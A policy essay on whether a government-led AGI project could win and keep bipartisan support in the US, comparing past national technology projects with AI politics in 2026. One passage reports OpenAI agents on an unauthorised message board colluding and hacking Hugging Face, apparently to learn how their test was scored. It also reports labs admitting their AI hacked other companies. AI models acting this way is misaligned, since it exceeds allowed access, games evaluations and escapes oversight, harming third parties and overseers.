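In these replies, Kluth and Tallarita show persuasively that we can learn about fear and rivalry from the bomb, but neither argues that a government could organise or fund AGI as it did the bomb. The China commission did make that comparison, and the differences in ownership, secrecy and purpose weaken it more than they weaken the lessons about fear and rivalry.

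### Winning support and keeping it

Both projects won funding quickly, during a crisis, from a small number of politicians. Roosevelt needed the support of only a few congressional leaders, and Kennedy asked Congress to fund a moon landing six weeks after Gagarin's flight. This supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that fear could make Washington act fast. Apollo also shows that a president can get such a programme through Congress without majority enthusiasm, if most people do not strongly object. People might object more strongly to a programme that frightened them or threatened their jobs.

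The bomb programme survived after the war because Congress replaced secrecy with a civilian commission and gave both parties access to information and a share in decisions. The Army's wartime methods did not help it keep political support in peacetime. The new arrangement lasted through a change of majority in Congress in its first week, but the overseers later became too friendly with the agency they oversaw.

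Apollo never faced a change of majority in Congress, since Democrats controlled both houses from 1955 until 1981. It survived two changes of president and the fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967. By then Congress had given NASA about $26 billion since Kennedy's request, and the goal was close enough that stopping would have looked wasteful. *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, a later study by Launius whose abstract appears in Cowing (2018), found that public support had mattered less to NASA than most people thought, and that a small base of supporters had carried its work forward.

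An AGI project could build a similar base, but the timing of its costs would be a problem. Apollo's annual cost fell as the landing approached, so NASA needed the most money while Congress was still keen. Belfield's plan for an AI project calls for a bigger and more expensive computing cluster at each stage. Its leaders would have to ask Congress for the largest sums several years after the crisis that started the project, when members might no longer be afraid.

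## Why did some later national technology projects outlast a change of party?

The national technology projects that outlasted a change of party usually had supporters well beyond the White House and could survive the loss of part of their plan. The Human Genome Project had both advantages. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, had neither, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion. Of the six projects below, a new party in the White House changed the name and main goal of only one, President Reagan's missile defence programme, and most of that programme's research continued.

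### How long federal programmes last

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tested the saying that government programmes never die, using federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to laws after they pass, summarised their results in a 2021 podcast interview with Matt Grossmann. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or ended, including a 1 percent chance of being ended. At those rates, between 34 and 40 percent of new programmes would change or end in their first decade. Programmes that get through that decade are much safer. About 15 percent of all programmes end within 20 years.

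Berry, Burden and Howell also found that a programme is in more danger once the balance of parties in Congress differs from what it was when the programme began.

*Congress in Reverse*, a book by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, finds a similar pattern in the repeal of laws. The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs a law. Congress is also more likely to repeal a law passed by the whole majority party alone than one passed with half of each party, even if both received the same number of votes. A ten-year AGI project would therefore face a rising risk of repeal throughout, and the risk would be higher if the project had passed on a party-line vote.

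Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that laws are more likely to keep their original form if they passed while one party controlled both Congress and the White House, according to *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013). This is compatible with the finding on repeal, because a party that controls both can still pass a law with votes from both parties, as the Democrats did with Apollo. A law can also escape repeal while later Congresses amend it heavily.

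In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik studies reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading. He argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of interests and create a new one. Groups that benefit may organise to defend the policy, and companies or consumers may make investments that would lose value if it ended. Opponents may also lose the institution through which they exerted influence. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it closed the agency that had set fares and routes, so an airline that wanted the old system back could no longer ask that agency to restore it.

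The 1986 tax reform, by contrast, removed many special tax breaks but left in place the lobbyists and committees that had created them. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the reform passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. Patashnik and Zelizer use this case to show that keeping the same party in power does not guarantee that a policy survives.

There is less evidence for Patashnik's theory than there is on how often programmes die. In *How to sustain reforms*, an admiring column on Patashnik's book, Kelman (2008) notes that the book rests on six case studies. One of them is the government purchasing reform of the 1990s, which Kelman had helped to lead. The theory is still useful as a warning. In the interview with Grossmann, Patashnik says to expect trouble when a policy spreads its benefits thinly and puts large, early losses on a few groups. An AGI project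 that took the companies' chips to make everyone a little safer would fit that description.

The timing of benefits also matters. Patashnik thinks President Obama's health law struggled at first partly because people could see its costs at once, while some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive.

### What a president's backing does to Congress

A president who champions a project can make it harder for the other party to support. Frances Lee's *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) examines Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and finds that the parties were consistently farther apart on the president's agenda than on other issues, even after allowing for the content of each issue. Lee argues that because the president leads one of the parties, his own side benefits when he succeeds, while the opposition gains little and may lose seats.

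Her most relevant result concerns issues on which the parties had no ideological reason to disagree. An extract from Ezra Klein's New Yorker article, published by Longreads, puts these at nearly 4,000 of about 8,600 votes and gives a mission to Mars as an example. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports that 39 percent of such issues ended in party-line votes, but 56 percent did when the president had taken a position. (Klein gives the first figure as a third.)

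*Does Presidential Intervention Undermine Consensus for NASA?* (Dreier 2016) reports that presidential involvement increased partisanship more on space, science and technology than on any other subject Lee studied. The parties already disagree about taxes, so a president's speech changes little there, but they had no settled disagreement about going to Mars until a president proposed it. A president's support could make a national AGI project partisan in the same way.

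*Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support* (Baker 2016) found a smaller effect in the House. It used more than 6,000 votes from 1971 to 2010, took each president's priorities from his most recent State of the Union speech, and compared members of the two parties who otherwise had identical voting records. On the president's priorities, the opposition member was about 6 percent less likely to support him. The gap widened when the president gave an issue more of his speech, but only when the other party controlled at least one chamber.

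Baker's 6 percent and Lee's 17 percentage points measure different things. Lee counts votes that split the parties, and a few members changing their minds can move a vote into that category when the parties are already close to splitting. Neither study can fully rule out that presidents choose issues the parties were already going to fight over. But both studies found an effect in the same direction, and Baker found no clear change in the effect over four decades.

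Congress can still agree, however. Curry and Lee (2019), in *Nonparty Government*, found that the coalitions that enact laws were nearly as bipartisan as in the 1970s. In *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026), they still take a more positive view of the polarised Congress than most of their colleagues do. Many party-line bills fail, and bills that become law usually need votes from both parties. A president's sponsorship may therefore do most of its damage before Congress has passed a law supporting the project.

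Dreier suggests that presidents who want to reach Mars should work quietly through the budget and avoid speeches like Kennedy's. NASA's science programme offers a model. Every ten years the National Academies, which advise the government on science, ask researchers in each field to agree on priorities. The Planetary Society's *The consensus problem* says those priorities stay the same whoever is president, while plans for astronauts keep changing. Yet money for human exploration has reached its highest level in decades, so a programme can keep its funding without a settled purpose.

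### Six factors to compare

Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist David Mayhew's list of reasons why a policy lasts. Mayhew gives most weight to whether the policy "seems to work" once it has started. His list and the research above suggest the first five of these questions. The sixth comes more from the history of large engineering projects.

- Does the project have its own statute, or only an executive order or an agency's plan behind it?
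- Can it spend its money over several years, or must it win a new appropriation every year?
- How many congressional districts gain from it?
- Do people identify it with one president?
- Has it produced results that voters and members of Congress can see?
- Can part of it fail without ending the rest?

### The collider and the space station

In June 1993 the House voted on two of Reagan's big science projects. It kept the space station by 216 votes to 215 on June 23, and voted 280–150 to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider the next day.

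Both projects had exceeded their original cost estimates, and both had the support of the new president, Bill Clinton. The collider was to smash protons together in a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. Its estimated cost had grown from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion. Reagan had proposed the space station in 1984 at a price of $8 billion, and by 1993 NASA had spent about $11 billion without putting any of it into orbit. Promises to cut the deficit, which many of the 110 new House members had made, do not explain the different results, because the station cost about $2 billion a year and Clinton had asked for only $640 million for the collider.

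Geography explains more. While 25 states were competing to host the collider, their members of Congress had a reason to support it. In November 1988 the Energy Department chose Texas. The project still bought parts from companies in most states, but the other 24 contenders had lost the main benefit, which was hosting it. The space station's money, by contrast, went through NASA's existing centres, including the ones that had run Apollo, which still employed thousands of people. Dreier credits these centres with giving NASA an unusually strong group of supporters in both parties.

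Physicists in other fields also opposed the collider, telling Congress that it would take money from cheaper research that was more likely to be useful. The government had hoped that other countries, especially Japan, would pay a large share, but Japan never agreed to. Cancelling the space station, by contrast, would have broken agreements that allies in Europe, Japan and Canada had signed in 1988.

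Clinton then gave the station a new purpose. He had already ordered a cheaper design, and in September 1993 he brought in Russia as a partner, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so they wouldn't sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles. In June 1994 the House voted 278–155 to keep the station. It was no longer Reagan's project, and people who didn't care about space could support it as foreign policy. The first piece reached orbit in 1998, and crews have lived aboard since November 2000.

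In September 1993 the Senate voted 57–42 to save the collider, and negotiators from the two chambers restored its funding. In October the House rejected their agreement by almost two to one. Congress provided $640 million to shut the project down. By then workers had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel that no one else could use.

Both fights crossed party lines. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the amendment to end the station, and another bipartisan pair led the campaign against the collider. A member's state often predicted these votes better than party did, which is not what Lee's research would suggest.

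### Missile defence after Reagan

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative studied ways to shoot them down, including with weapons in space, and critics called it Star Wars. Few technical projects have been so closely identified with one president. Congress regularly gave it less than he asked for. By 1993 it had cost about $30 billion without producing a working defence of the country.

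Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced the end of the Star Wars era in May 1993. He renamed the office in charge and told it to concentrate on the shorter-range missiles that threatened American troops abroad. The new focus was easy to defend after the 1991 Gulf War, when television viewers had seen Patriot missiles apparently destroy Iraqi Scuds. This was the programme's most useful visible result, but later studies found that Patriots had hit far fewer Scuds than the Army first claimed.

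In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. The next March the Senate voted 97–3, and the House 317–105, for bills to defend the whole United States against a limited missile attack, and President Clinton signed the resulting law. In 2025 President Trump revived the idea of putting weapons in space with a plan he calls Golden Dome. Republicans put about $25 billion towards missile defence in that year's reconciliation law, this time without Democratic votes.

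The Strategic Defense Initiative survived by giving up its original aim. It had offices, contractors and many separate lines of research, so Aspin could drop the space weapons and keep much of the rest. An AGI project could survive in the same way, but this might not please the people who voted for it. A programme that Congress approved to make AI controllable could lose that goal and continue as a supplier of military AI.

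### An earlier programme for machine intelligence

The closest American forerunner of an AGI project was the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, launched it in 1983, the same year as Star Wars, but it got much less attention. Japan had recently announced a national effort to build intelligent computers, and DARPA used this to argue for more money. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years, according to the programme's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

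DARPA designed the initiative in layers. Faster chips and computers with many processors would support software that could see, understand speech and reason. Three military demonstrations would use that software: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle. DARPA scheduled advances in each layer to be ready when the layer above needed them.

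The middle layer fell behind schedule. In 1985 the Army's vehicle followed a road at walking pace, and shadows could confuse it. Expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, worked on narrow problems but were hard to extend. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted these methods, took over DARPA's computing office and sharply cut funding for AI.

No election caused this, since Republicans held the White House from the programme's launch until January 1993. One new manager could redirect the programme because no statute protected it and few people outside DARPA and its contractors would miss it. Most members of Congress had probably never heard of it. By the early 1990s much of the effort had moved into high-performance computing, which had customers in universities, national laboratories and industry. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator, sponsored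 a law dedicated to high-performance computing, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in 1991.

DARPA's AI research did produce a useful planning program, which the military used to schedule the movement of troops and supplies during the build-up to the Gulf War. But this came several years after the cuts. A modern project would have better technology, and its early results would be easier to see. It could still fail in the same way if its managers committed to one method and their successors stopped believing it would work.

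### Genes and vaccines

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. The Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran it together. It formally began in October 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years, and it finished in April 2003, two years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. During that time the White House changed party twice, and Republicans took both houses of Congress in 1995 after decades of Democratic control of the House.

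The Human Genome Project did all this on annual appropriations. Having two agencies helped, because each had its own supporters. Pete Domenici, one of the project's early champions, was a Republican senator from New Mexico, where the Energy Department had a laboratory at Los Alamos. The NIH had supporters in both parties and funded medical schools across the country. A 1993 law also gave the NIH's genome centre a statutory basis.

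The Human Genome Project was easy to divide because different laboratories could take different chromosomes, and a delay at one did not stop the others. Long before the project finished, it also produced useful results, such as maps that helped researchers find the genes behind particular diseases. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would read the genome first. This might have given Congress a reason to stop paying for the public project, but the project sped up and promised to keep its data free. Clinton announced the first draft in June 2000 with the leaders of both efforts beside him.

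The project also set aside 3 percent of its budget, and later 5 percent, to study the ethical and legal problems it might cause. One of these was that insurers or employers might use people's genes against them. Congress banned this in 2008, by votes of 95–0 in the Senate and 414–1 in the House. But the ban came 13 years after the first bill on the subject and five years after the project had finished.

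Operation Warp Speed was much faster. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020 to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines, and had committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. Much of the money came from emergency laws that Congress had passed almost unanimously, and some of it could be spent over several years. The government backed six main vaccine candidates using three kinds of technology, and had companies start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The first two vaccines were in use by December, though some of the other candidates arrived late or never reached American patients.

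The Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed but kept the contracts and bought more doses. The programme passed easily from one party to the other, but support for its vaccines split along party lines. Before the 2020 election some Democrats said they would not trust a vaccine on Trump's word alone. A year later about nine in ten Democrats had taken at least one dose, against about six in ten Republicans, and President Biden's attempt to require vaccination or testing at large employers had become a partisan fight. In August 2025 Trump's own health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the programme's two earliest successes.

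This fits Lee's theory better than it first seems, because support for the vaccines followed the president promoting them at the time rather than the one who had paid for them. An AGI project's contracts might likewise survive an election, but half the country might still reject the system the project built.

### What Biden's AI order secured

Operation Warp Speed had no statute of its own, but Biden inherited its signed contracts and a vaccine that people were queuing for. Biden's main executive order on AI left Trump much less to keep, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden issued it.

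The order's requirement that companies report on their largest training runs relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but this did not protect it because the act allowed a president to demand such reports without obliging the next one to do so. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them. The Republican platform that summer had promised to repeal the order. Trump could therefore keep that promise with a signature, and no company lost a contract or an investment as a result.

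Some related work continued. The government's AI Safety Institute, which had begun testing companies' models, got a new name and narrower aims in June 2025. A pilot programme that gives university researchers access to computers and AI models also survived. Both had staff and users, and Patashnik would roughly predict that such programmes tend to last.

Executive orders sometimes survive a change of party. Biden left in force Trump's 2019 order on AI research, probably because it required little of companies and nobody had campaigned against it. The National AI Initiative, which coordinates federal research, has stronger protection because Congress put it in law. It was part of the annual defence bill that Trump vetoed in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. A president who disliked the initiative could neglect it but would need Congress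 to repeal it.

### Scoring the cases

The table scores each project at about the time of its hardest test. A "yes" always means the factor favoured survival and counts as one point. A "partly" counts as half a point.

| | Super Collider, 1993 | Space station, 1993 | Strategic Defense Initiative, 1993 | Strategic Computing, 1987 | Human Genome Project, 1995 | Operation Warp Speed, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
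| Own statute | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Multi-year money | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Many districts gain | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Not tied to one president | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible results | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Part can fail | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Points | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| What happened | Cancelled | Survived | Lost its name and main goal | Faded out by 1993 | Finished early | Contracts continued |

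The scores may match the outcomes so well because anyone who assigns them already knows how the projects ended. Another scorer could take a point from the station or give one to the collider. There is also no good reason to weight all six factors equally. A single vote in the House could have put the station among the cancelled projects, with the collider, without changing any of its scores.

Several of the cases fit the research badly. Patashnik expects investments that are hard to undo to protect a policy, but the collider was cancelled despite its tunnel. The best defence of his theory is that the investment has to belong to people who can fight for the policy, and most of the people who stood to lose from the collider's cancellation were in Texas. The Strategic Defense Initiative was tied to one president and produced little for the money spent on it, yet missile defence later won 97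 votes in the Senate. A new threat from North Korea probably contributed more to that support than anything in the programme's design.

The cases are also weak evidence about the effect of elections. Democrats controlled Congress both before and after the 1992 election, so a new majority did not cancel the collider, although the many new members probably hurt its chances. Strategic Computing lost its focus under one party. The genome project had no serious trouble after the largest change in party control, in 1995.

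Multi-year funding is almost untested among these six projects, since five depended mainly on annual votes. Two of those five did well, so it is not essential. It might still have helped the collider, which was no use half built.

Six cases are too few to separate six possible causes, since even plain yes-or-no answers would allow 64 combinations. Three of the tests also came in 1993, when the Soviet Union had just collapsed and Congress was trying to cut the deficit, so the same conditions may have hurt all three projects. Berry, Burden and Howell studied far more programmes, but only domestic ones. Their data therefore exclude missile defence and Strategic Computing, the two projects here whose purposes most resemble those of a national AGI project.

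## Where do Republicans and Democrats stand?

Neither party has an agreed position on a government-led AGI project, and none of the main AI bills before Congress in 2026 would create one. The Republicans most likely to support a project want to beat China. Others want the government to leave AI companies alone, and a few want it to restrict them. The Democrats most active on the subject want binding rules, and the party's left wants to ban superintelligence altogether. From January 2027 a Republican president will face a Democratic House and Senate, so neither party could authorise or fund a project by itself.

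### From the July attack to the December meeting

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

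Aschenbrenner expected an incident like this to lead to a government project, but politicians mostly asked for rules. Early in September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In their statement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they quoted messages from the July agents, such as "We should obey collective", and complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They added that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

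Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations on 22 September that he would "encourage it, not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A week later he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors, and have independent committees oversee the teams. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026).

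On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and has 120 days to report. If the 120 days began that day, the report is due on 12 February 2027. The Force also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

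The Force's report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harms of overregulation. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. None of these topics involves building a model.

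Two House Democrats criticised the Force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's objection matters more to anyone who hopes to make the Force the headquarters of an AGI project, because the next president could abolish it without Congress.

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By the next morning they had at least 228 House seats to the Republicans' 139, and 54 Senate seats to 44, according to Associated Press and New York Times counts in Boston 25 News' *Democrats capture both chambers of Congress* (2026). Many House races were still open, and NBC News expected the Democrats to reach at least 255 seats (NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026)). The two undecided Senate races were in Alaska, where the Republican led narrowly,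 and Mississippi, which was nearly tied. The main concerns in the election were the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country, rather than AI (The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026)).

A month later, on 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord, which were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. Each also aims to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The new Congress will therefore be in session by the time it is clear whether the companies have kept most of these promises.

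### Republicans and their allies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is the best-known advocate of private development with little regulation. The administration has adopted much of this approach. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models. In June, Trump also made it voluntary for developers to share models with the government before release. Some in Congress also want to stop the states from regulating AI. A House bill from September 2025, listed by Congress Docket as the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, would temporarily override certain state laws that restrict AI models.

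Republicans who agree with Sacks would oppose a project that took over companies or dictated what they trained. They could probably accept something like the Genesis Mission, and perhaps large federal purchases of AI. Sacks has left his government post, but the Force lists him as an outside participant, so he can still argue to it against state control.

Other Republicans care most about staying ahead of China and are more comfortable with federal coordination. The stated purpose of Clayton's Force is to keep the US ahead of China, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Some senators have also shown interest in giving the Pentagon a role. According to Congress Docket's summary, S. 2604 would have required the Defense Department to set up an AGI steering committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs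 of Staff.

This is where a state-led project would find most of its Republican votes. The terms would probably resemble the China commission's plan, with federal contracts, priority for chips, tight security and private ownership. But Trump thinks the present system is working. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he said in September (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). If he believes private companies are winning, he has little reason to take command of them. Kennedy asked for Apollo when the Soviet Union was ahead, and a Chinese breakthrough might change Republican minds just as fast.

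Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, distrusts AI companies. He said the risks of Big Tech's AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). With Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, he introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the only one of the main bills to mention nationalisation.

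The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, if the energy secretary asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. One of the programme's eight tasks is to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill would not itself nationalise anything, and Congress would have to pass another law to use any of these options.

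The options are meant to help with "preventing or managing" superintelligence, so the state might take over a laboratory to shut its work down. The bill also defines superintelligence broadly enough to include some systems that most people would call AGI. An AI would qualify if it could match people in most fields, work alone for long periods, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

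Hawley might therefore support state control if it weakened the companies. He would have less reason to support Aschenbrenner's joint venture, which would give the same companies federal money and protection from competition.

### Democrats and the left

Many Democrats want legal limits on AI companies but not government ownership of them. Blumenthal's bill with Hawley is one example. Trahan worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" with a section on frontier models (Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026)). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Possible presidential candidates also want limits, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who in September published a plan to regulate AI.

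Some of their proposals are milder than their speeches. Gottheimer, who asked whether the Force would produce real protections, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with the New York Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would have the government's standards institute publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams points out that following them would be voluntary.

None of these Democrats has proposed that the government build AGI. Some could probably vote for a project if Congress wrote its powers into law, required the laboratories to report incidents, and paired the project with talks with China. They may be unwilling to let Hegseth's Pentagon run the project after the department's dispute with Anthropic.

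Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would oppose a government-led project to build AGI. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September (S. 5493) and in the House the next day (H.R. 10538). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

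The act would first pause work on advanced AI systems. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a limit that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust every year. Training GPT-4 took about twice that many, so the pause would probably apply to everything the leading laboratories are now developing. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release a new one, until a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. That could take a long time, and a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Afterwards, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing anything to the public.

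Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, but they changed the definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AGI. The bill they introduced defines it as AI that exceeds people across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity (their press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), so the ban might no longer cover AI that only matches people.

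A national project would probably not escape the bill's ban for long. The bill also prohibits systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, alter their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar says the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself, which is how most supporters expect a national project to succeed. The ban applies to any "person or entity", so it would presumably stop the government's contractors even if a court decided that it did not bind the government. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

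The department would give the state broad power over AI, but only to inspect, approve and forbid. Sanders and Casar might accept publicly funded research on narrower systems, since Casar has praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns against the race with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants a ban and a pause at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1".

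Sanders also leads the campaign for public ownership. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to companies that bring in more than $200 million a year from AI, including data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics (The Trusted Professional). Companies such as Google would have to split off their AI businesses first.

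Sanders estimates that the fund would own shares worth $7 trillion. A 5 percent dividend would bring in $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. That is more than an Apollo-sized AGI project would cost, but he wants to send the money to households and later spend it on needs such as health care and housing. The $350 billion depends on companies that are now spending heavily on data centres being able to pay such a dividend.

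A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list that Congress drew up, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block a company's decisions but would need other shareholders' support to force one through. This would suit Sanders, who says the public should be able to "slow it down", better than it would suit someone who wanted the state to direct a crash programme.

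Sanders's two bills conflict. If investors value AI companies partly because they expect superintelligence, banning it would reduce the $7 trillion he wants to share out. The bills are compatible only if control of the companies matters more to him than the dividends.

Milder forms of public ownership have support outside the left. Newsday reports that Trump and Sam Altman have shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI, and Quartz (2026) notes that Altman has called for a public wealth fund. People can support such a fund without supporting a state project, though a few might see a state project as a way to get the public its share.

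Advocates of nationalisation, such as Schneier and Nathan Sanders, go further than anyone in Congress. They could support a state-led project that was open to the public and not mainly military. They have no votes in Congress, and their plan depends on a market collapse that would also make AI look like a poor investment for taxpayers.

### Which steps need both parties

All the bills described here will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The table assumes that Democrats start the next Congress with 54 to 56 senators, depending on the results in Alaska and Mississippi.

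| Step | What it takes | Could one party do it in 2027–28? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a project by statute | A House majority, 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature | No; Democrats need Trump and four to six Republican senators |
| Fund it through an annual appropriation | The same | No |
| Fund it through reconciliation | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature | No; Democrats have the votes and Trump has the veto |
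| Override a veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | No; Democrats need 11 to 13 Republican senators, and about 35 House Republicans if they hold 255 seats |
| Approve a treaty with China | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | No |
| Appoint senior officials to run it | The president's nomination and a Senate majority | No |
| Start a programme by executive order | The president, with money and powers he already has | Yes, the Republican president |
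| Investigate the project or the companies | A majority on a congressional committee | Yes, the Democrats |

From January, Republicans can no longer use reconciliation as they did in 2025. Democrats could change the Senate's rules to pass ordinary bills with 51 votes, but Trump could still veto them. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he said after the election. But he also needs Democrats, because he depends on Congress to fund any project and to keep renewing the Defense Production Act.

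If the two sides cannot agree on a budget, Congress will probably pass more stopgap acts like the current one, which limits new programmes. A deadlock would therefore hold back a new government project, while private companies could carry on. It would also block a ban, because Sanders and Casar would need the same votes in Congress to pass one.

A law could pass without much Republican support, since it would need only six of the party's 46 senators. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the Republicans most willing to vote with Democrats, lost her seat in November. Trump's endorsement would probably bring many more Republican votes, but Lee's research suggests it would also lose Democratic ones.

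Trump could still start a project from the White House, perhaps by expanding the Genesis Mission or giving the Super Intelligence Task Force new duties. Democrats would have committee chairs, subpoena power and a say in the next budget. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), they would probably investigate the AI companies whether or not he started one.

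### Shared aims and incompatible ones

Almost every group wants the government to know more about what happens inside AI labs. Hawley and Blumenthal would require labs to hand over model weights, Sanders and Casar would monitor models throughout development, and the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting. The groups disagree about whether disclosure should be mandatory, but even the White House wants to see models before release.

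Republicans and Democrats both want to keep advanced AI away from hostile governments. The AI OVERWATCH Act (2026), a Senate bill on AI exports, has sponsors from both parties, and Sanders and Casar include export controls in their plan. China hawks support such controls to preserve an American lead, whereas Sanders and Casar want to stop superintelligence everywhere. Either goal would justify better security at AI laboratories.

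A single programme could serve these aims by testing models, studying how to control them, protecting their weights and helping scientists use them. Most China hawks and some supporters of a ban could vote for it. But it would fall short of a national AGI project, because companies would still decide what to build.

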